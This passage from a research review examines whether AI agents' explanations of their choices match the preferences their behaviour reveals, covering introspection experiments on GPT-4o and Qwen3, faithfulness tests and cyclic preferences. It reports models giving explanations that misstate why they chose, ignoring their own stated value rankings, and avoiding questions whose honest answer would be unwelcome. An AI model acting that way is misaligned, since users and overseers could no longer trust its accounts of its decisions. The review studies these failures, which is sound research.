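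Amitai and colleagues had selected situations in which the second-best action led to a very different outcome. When they instead selected situations by how often the car encountered them, the results depended on how informative each situation was. In the less informative ones, people did worse than a coin toss with the videos or the bars alone, but having both still helped.

### Liking an explanation that is wrong

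*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which a language model explained another agent's behaviour. Participants found its explanations more helpful than ones from fixed templates, but less helpful than ones written by people.

In interviews, some participants recognized that one type of explanation did not fit the agent's strategy. They still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been right about an agent with a different strategy. The researchers conclude that people tend to accept explanations too readily. If so, asking people which explanation they find helpful is a poor way to detect false ones, because even people who notice the mistake may not rate the explanation lower.

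Measuring what people do with an explanation avoids this problem. In *Comparative Explanations* (2025), users chose between options themselves, and the researchers scored their choices. Users who saw explanations comparing the options averaged 1.83, the same as a selector that makes no mistakes. Users without explanations did significantly worse. This shows that comparisons can help people apply a preference, although the users were not trying to work out why an agent had chosen something.

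### Which conditions the studies tested

The experiments provide the most evidence on one of the five conditions for an informative answer, that it specify how the rejected option was worse. The coffee study compared an abstract valuing with a concrete one, and the studies of robots, games and cars measured what people gained from seeing how the options differed. None of these studies compared "I preferred X to Y" alone with the same sentence plus a reason.

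Researchers have also begun to test whether the foil should be the one the listener has in mind, and the 2024 experiment varied the foil to do so. For agents that explain their own actions, the only support is still Winikoff's guess about why his results were mixed. He could test it by asking participants what they expected before showing them an explanation.

The studies provide only indirect evidence on whether listeners could already have inferred the preference. Groups given no explanation show how much people can infer from behaviour alone, which was very little for the cars on the motorway. But the researchers didn't vary how much people knew beforehand. A study could do this by telling some participants the agent's priorities in advance and checking whether the same explanation then taught them less.

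The studies also didn't vary whether the rejected option was available. In the coffee study, people liked explanations that mentioned unavailable options, but nobody checked whether they could tell an option the agent couldn't choose from one it could have chosen but liked less. A simple test would be to ask participants what the agent would do if someone lent it money.

Whether a preference also holds in other cases matters most for predicting what an agent will do, but there is little evidence on this. Amitai and colleagues asked participants about a car's general priorities after four situations, but didn't ask them to predict what it would do in a new one. Anderson and colleagues did ask for predictions in new situations, but participants' predictions didn't clearly improve.

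## Whether the stated preference is what produced the choice

A listener usually can't tell from an explanation alone whether the preference it cites led to the choice. The connection depends on how the agent generates its explanations. Suppose Jo owns two coffee-fetching robots. The first scores each place with an additive value function, goes to the place with the highest score, and derives its explanation from the same scores. If Jo raises the weight on price, its choices and explanations change together. The second robot chooses the same way, but a separate program writes its explanations by imitating ones that earlier customers liked. Those explanations may be true, but nothing in the design makes them match the scores.

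Klein's value functions and the reward differences of Juozapaitis and colleagues work like the first robot. CrystalBox is closer to the second because its explainer is trained separately. Winikoff's valuings always agree with the choice, but only because his function derives them from the choice. Language models are harder to classify because one network produces both the choice and the explanation, but different parts of the network may produce each.

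An agent's report of its preferences is faithful if it matches the preferences revealed in its choices. Researchers can measure this without examining the agent's internals. They estimate from many choices how much weight the agent gives each factor, then compare those weights with the ones it reports.

### What people know about their own choices

People can resemble the second robot. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices, and mostly explain them by guessing or inventing reasons afterwards. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes choice blindness, an effect that Johansson and colleagues demonstrated in 2005. Participants choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then show them a face and ask why they chose it. On some trials it is the face they rejected, and they still explain why it is more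 attractive. Those reasons can't have led to the choice, because they favour the face the participants rejected. Researchers have since found the effect in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, reached a more favourable conclusion about choices between options with several attributes. In three studies with 300 people each, participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and correlated them with the reported ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of weights line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and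 0.57 in the study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so most of them could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. But without the people who used only one attribute, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Participants could have inferred their weights by watching their own choices, or guessed them from what people generally like. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have had information the observers lacked, plausibly from introspection.

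Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, if any, which is still better than the 17% expected from guessing. Someone like Jo might correctly say that quality matters most to him, but wrongly say that he weighed it against price when he had ignored price. The researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which favoured accurate reports.

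### Giving a model preferences it has never read

A similar test on a language model must rule out that the model is simply repeating what people usually prefer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Each character chose the option that scored highest on an additive value function with these weights. The researchers then trained both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training examples never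 included the weights.

After training, each model made 50 new choices for every character. Plunkett and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate which weights it was now using. This method looks for the weights v₁ to v₅ that best fit the choices, on the assumption that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁d₁ + … + v₅d₅)),

where dᵢ is how much higher A is than B on attribute i. If the model usually chooses condos with lower ceilings when the other attributes are equal, for instance, the weight of ceiling height comes out negative. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences.

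In separate conversations, the researchers told each model to imagine being the character facing such a choice and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten reports per character. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the model used in its choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Since the model never chose and reported in the same conversation, it couldn't have inferred the weights from choices it had just made.

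The two models might also have kept some of their original tastes, which would make part of the result guessable. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues gave the same questions to versions of the models without this training. These versions' reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which account for about 55% of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the accuracy that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison is rough because the figures for people are averages of a separate correlation for each person, while those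 for the models pool the attributes of all the characters.

The third experiment tested preferences that the researchers had not instilled in the models. Each model used its existing assumptions about 100 new characters to make 100 choices for each one, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would choose. Training on accurate reports for the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

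This transfer matters most in practice, because users want to know about preferences that nobody designed. But the result is easier to explain away. Without random weights, a model could use common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and use it again to guess sensible weights. The training may have improved the guess, or taught the model to express it as numbers. A control like Morris and colleagues' observers would help. If a different model could guess the weights equally well from the choices, the reports would not be evidence of special knowledge.

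### Why an accurate report may have another source

Suppose Jo has heard that academics are fussy about coffee, so he tells Ann that quality matters most to him. This happens to be true, but he would still say it if his tastes changed, because he is relying on what he has heard about academics. His report is accurate, but it has a different cause from his choice.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded, and suggest that a model whose reports are accurate for some other reason might be a "correct confabulator".

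Random weights rule out a lucky guess about Macbeth, but they don't guarantee that the reports are grounded in what produces the choices. The training examples could have changed one part of the network that governs choices and another that governs descriptions of Macbeth. The choices and reports would then agree because the same examples shaped both, although neither depends on the other or on a common store of preferences. If someone later altered only the part that governs choices, the reports would become false. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim that their models introspected.

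One way to look for a connection between a stated preference and a choice is to change the situation and check whether the explanation changes when the choice does. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. A model judges this act and explains that staying late seems generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the judgement changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. However, they describe this test as a substitute for observing the model's internal computation. Hidden factors, such as habits from training, can influence the choice and the explanation separately.

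Another approach is to test whether explanations help an observer predict a model's other choices. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they improved prediction for every model tested, by 3.8% to 10.8%. But some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma about a car and pedestrians, a model's explanation implied that it would not swerve if the pedestrians' genders were swapped, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma. Explanations can therefore be informative on average and still give the wrong reason for a particular choice.

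### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

To look for grounding directly, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with random preferences on Qwen3 models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. They trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. They again trained only on choices.

Models of every size learned to choose well, but in the main comparison of sizes, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, so these models tended to report a high weight where their choices showed a low one. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

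With better training settings, the largest model made good choices long before it could accurately report the preferences behind them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights in its choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. So even a model that reliably chooses by a preference may be unable to report it.

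This delay didn't occur in Gemma-4, another family of models, where either the two abilities rose together or the reports stayed inaccurate. In one run with Qwen3, letting the model reason before it answered kept its reports fairly accurate throughout. Many current models reason this way, so the early version's poor reports may not be typical of them.

Atkinson and colleagues next looked for where in the network the preferences were. The model processes text through 64 successive layers. They removed the adapter from one layer after another and found that the later version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They suspect that the preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the network that produce descriptions to use them.

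An experiment with a 40-layer model supports this idea. After all its layers were trained, the model could not report its preferences accurately, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much better. Training only later layers didn't help, so the improvement can't simply come from training fewer layers.

For their main test, the researchers made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the choices of one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns with a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't.

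The researchers confirmed that the patterns had real effects by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. In the faithful models, they could reproduce a given share of the adapter's effect with 8 to 12 times fewer parts. This result, which they obtained without reading the reports, is better evidence of a common cause than any match between reported and fitted weights.

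The test can't yet certify a particular model. The scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence against a report. All the faithful models were also built on the version with 3,000 training steps, and all the unfaithful ones on the version with 1,000, so the extra training might have made choosing and reporting more alike for some reason other than faithfulness. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller analysis that compared 100 characters within the early version. Characters with more accurate reports again had higher similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

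Both studies also use unusually simple preferences. The models play characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos, the preferences are weighted sums of five attributes, and the reports are lists of numbers. When someone asks an assistant why it recommended one hotel over another, the reason may depend on the conversation and may not be a weighted sum, and the assistant has to put it into words. A model could therefore pass the tests in these studies and still give a false reason for recommending the hotel.

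### Stated and revealed preferences in current models

Researchers have also compared what models report with what they choose when nobody has trained preferences into them. They borrow two terms from economics. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses "stated preferences" for the principles a model endorses when asked general questions, and "revealed preferences" for the patterns in its decisions about concrete cases.

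In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a model diagnose a patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or defer the decision. They separately asked the model how likely the illness was. They needed this probability because a diagnosis of illness could result from either a preference for avoiding missed illnesses or a high estimate of the probability of illness.

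Leaving deferral aside, suppose a missed illness is r times as costly as a false alarm. With probability p of illness, it is better to diagnose the patient as ill when

p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + r).

If a model reports that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness is above 10%. If it only does so above 20%, its choices imply that a missed illness is four times as bad. A doctor who relied on its report would wrongly expect it to diagnose illness when the probability is between 10% and 20%.

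Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models chose fairly consistently, but all of them had trouble describing the costs that best fitted their choices and adopting costs that the researchers gave them.

Such a gap doesn't always mean the report is wrong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which studies people who rate AI responses, gives three reasons stated and fitted weights could differ. People may lack insight into themselves, researchers may measure an attribute differently from how people perceive it, or the result may come from averaging and unreliable data. The same applies to machines. If a model reports that it values "quiet surroundings" but researchers measure distance from a main road, the report may be more accurate than the fitted weight suggests.

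The gap between stated preferences and choices also depends on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, with the values they favoured in moral dilemmas. The two rankings agreed more closely when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few firm choices remained.

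Mahajan and colleagues then gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. If the ranking had guided the model's choices, or could easily do so, this instruction should have made them follow the ranking more closely. Many models, including those in the Claude family, followed it less closely. A model may therefore seem sincere in ranking truthfulness above privacy without using that ranking to decide anything.

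Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the "revealed" preferences in *Alignment Revisited* are still answers about imaginary cases. They had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models for their reasons. It would be useful to know whether a model that avoids an unwelcome answer would admit this or say that it found the other question more interesting.

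### When no ordering fits the choices

A report can also fail because the agent has no preference ordering to report. Suppose a robot makes three choices between pairs of places:

- Between the shop and the kitchen, it chooses the shop.
- Between the kitchen and Ann's office, it chooses the kitchen.
- Between Ann's office and the shop, it chooses Ann's office.

An agent that followed a ranking of the three places without ties would choose the top place over both of the others. The robot rejects each place once, so none of them can be at the top, and no such ranking fits. Scores don't work either, because the shop would need a higher score than the kitchen, the kitchen a higher score than the office, and the office a higher score than the shop. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point about the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn comparisons into scores. The model can't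 represent a cycle of preferences because it gives each option a single score.

A program that explained each choice separately could produce three fluent explanations: the shop has better coffee than the kitchen, the kitchen is nearer than the office, and the office is cheaper than the shop. Each might cite a real difference, but the listener would notice that the preferences are circular only after hearing all three.

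One cycle could be an accident. Suppose a robot ranks the shop first, the kitchen second and the office third, but makes the wrong choice one time in ten. It will produce the cycle above 8.1% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and the opposite cycle 0.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 9% in total. Researchers therefore need repeated choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) counts an ordering as a fit only if, for every pair of options, a model's choices agree with it at least a set share of the time, which is never less than half.

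In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test on seven models. Suppose an agent chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. If its choices come from one set of scores plus random noise, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman over the athlete. The effect remained when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

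They propose that such a model has several orderings and uses a different one on different occasions. Condorcet found long ago that a group of voters can produce a cycle in this way. Suppose the robot uses these three orderings equally often:

1. Shop, kitchen, office
2. Kitchen, office, shop
3. Office, shop, kitchen

The robot then chooses the shop over the kitchen, the kitchen over the office, and the office over the shop, each two times out of three. On this account, "I preferred the shop to the kitchen" could correctly explain today's choice without reliably predicting tomorrow's. The robot would have to report which ordering it had used, and perhaps how often it uses the others.

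The proposal often improved predictions, but it can't account for every cycle. For several combinations of model and task, Chawla and colleagues' method found only one ordering, although their test had ruled out a single ordering with noise. The models also answered inconsistently when asked which of two cities had more people, presumably because they knew too little about the populations rather than because their values conflicted. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several orderings, not that the orderings exist inside them.

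Some cycles come from the order in which the options are listed. A model that always takes the first option will produce the robot's cycle if it sees "shop or kitchen", "kitchen or office" and "office or shop". Wang and colleagues found that models with a strong bias towards one position were more likely to have cyclic preferences. They argue that the source doesn't matter because the choices are incoherent either way, but it does matter for an explanation. "I took the first option" is true and lets the listener predict the next choice, while an explanation that compared the coffee would be false.

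When models chose among questions to answer in Wang and colleagues' study, the more capable ones were less likely to produce cycles (correlation of −0.67). The trend was weaker without the models that had strong position biases.

### When the other options change the choice

An agent's choice between two options can depend on what else is on offer, as with the apple, the banana and the coconut. Suppose a robot's rule is to buy the best coffee on offer but never the most expensive. Offered Ann's free coffee and the shop's better $5 coffee, it goes to Ann's office. If a hotel café that charges $10 is added to the list, the shop is no longer the most expensive option, so the robot goes to the shop instead.

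After the second choice, the robot could explain that it preferred the shop to Ann's office because the shop has better coffee. But the coffee was just as good when the robot rejected the shop. An accurate explanation has to include the rule and the café. The same problem arises for Nunes's program, because its choice of apartment can depend on which others are available.

Adding a neutral answer can have a similar effect on language models. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, a forced choice always produced a winner. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. If a model would have answered "depends" when allowed to, then "I preferred truthfulness to privacy" reflects the form of the question more than it reflects the model. The model could more accurately say that it had to pick one.

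### Lack of ability that looks like preference

Suppose Jo walks past Ann's open office and buys coffee at the shop because he has never managed to work her pod machine. If Ann concludes that he prefers the shop's coffee, she is wrong, and she could change his behaviour by showing him which button to press. The same mistake is easy to make with learned agents. When Wang and colleagues gave models free time and a set of tools, some of the weaker models got confused and stopped early. An observer who saw only the short sessions might think these models preferred to do little.

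Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a way to tell whether two learned policies behave differently because their preferences differ or because one is badly trained. A policy determines which action an agent takes in each situation. In their example, a simulated car has to merge into a lane with another car in it. A cautious policy slows down and merges behind the other car, while a policy that gives more weight to progress speeds up and merges in front. A badly trained policy may do something different from both, but only because it hasn't learned to merge.

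The method runs one policy until the other would choose a different action. It then lets each policy continue from that point for a set number of steps, 10 in the experiment, and records where each ends up. A disagreement counts as a difference of preference only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Both policies are confident.** For each policy, the method converts its estimates for the possible actions into shares that add up to 1. The average of the two policies' largest shares has to be above 0.8.
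2. **They rate the starting point similarly.** On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates of how much reward they can still get differ by less than 0.1.
3. **They are similarly satisfied with where they end up.** Each policy rates its own outcome, and these ratings also differ by less than 0.1.

The third condition is the most useful for detecting a lack of ability. If two policies see the same potential in a situation but one ends up much less satisfied, that policy probably failed to get the outcome it preferred. If both are satisfied with different outcomes, they probably have different preferences.

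Gajcin and colleagues compared a cautious policy, which gave progress no weight, with four others that gave it increasing weight:

| Weight of progress | Disagreements | Counted as differences of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The policy with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car, so finding no difference of preference there was correct. The other three merged in front. As a check, the researchers compared pairs of policies with the same weights and amount of training. These pairs disagreed about 1,800 to 2,900 times, but none of the disagreements met all three conditions. Nor did any disagreement with a policy that had received only a tenth of the training. Treating every different action as a sign of a different preference would have produced thousands of false findings.

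The result depends on the thresholds, as Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge. It also depends on the policies' estimates of their own success. A poor driver that overrates its position could produce estimates as high as a good driver's, and the method would then count its error as a preference. The method can also miss real preferences, since a badly trained policy may have different preferences and also be bad at satisfying them.

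Finding that two policies differ in their preferences doesn't identify what those preferences are. Gajcin and colleagues' program compares the outcomes that the two policies reach and lists the features that differ significantly. It explains the cautious policy as preferring smaller values for both position coordinates, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. But the two policies had the same weights for everything except progress. The program therefore reports five differences in preference when there was only one, because it can't separate what a policy valued from the side effects of pursuing it.
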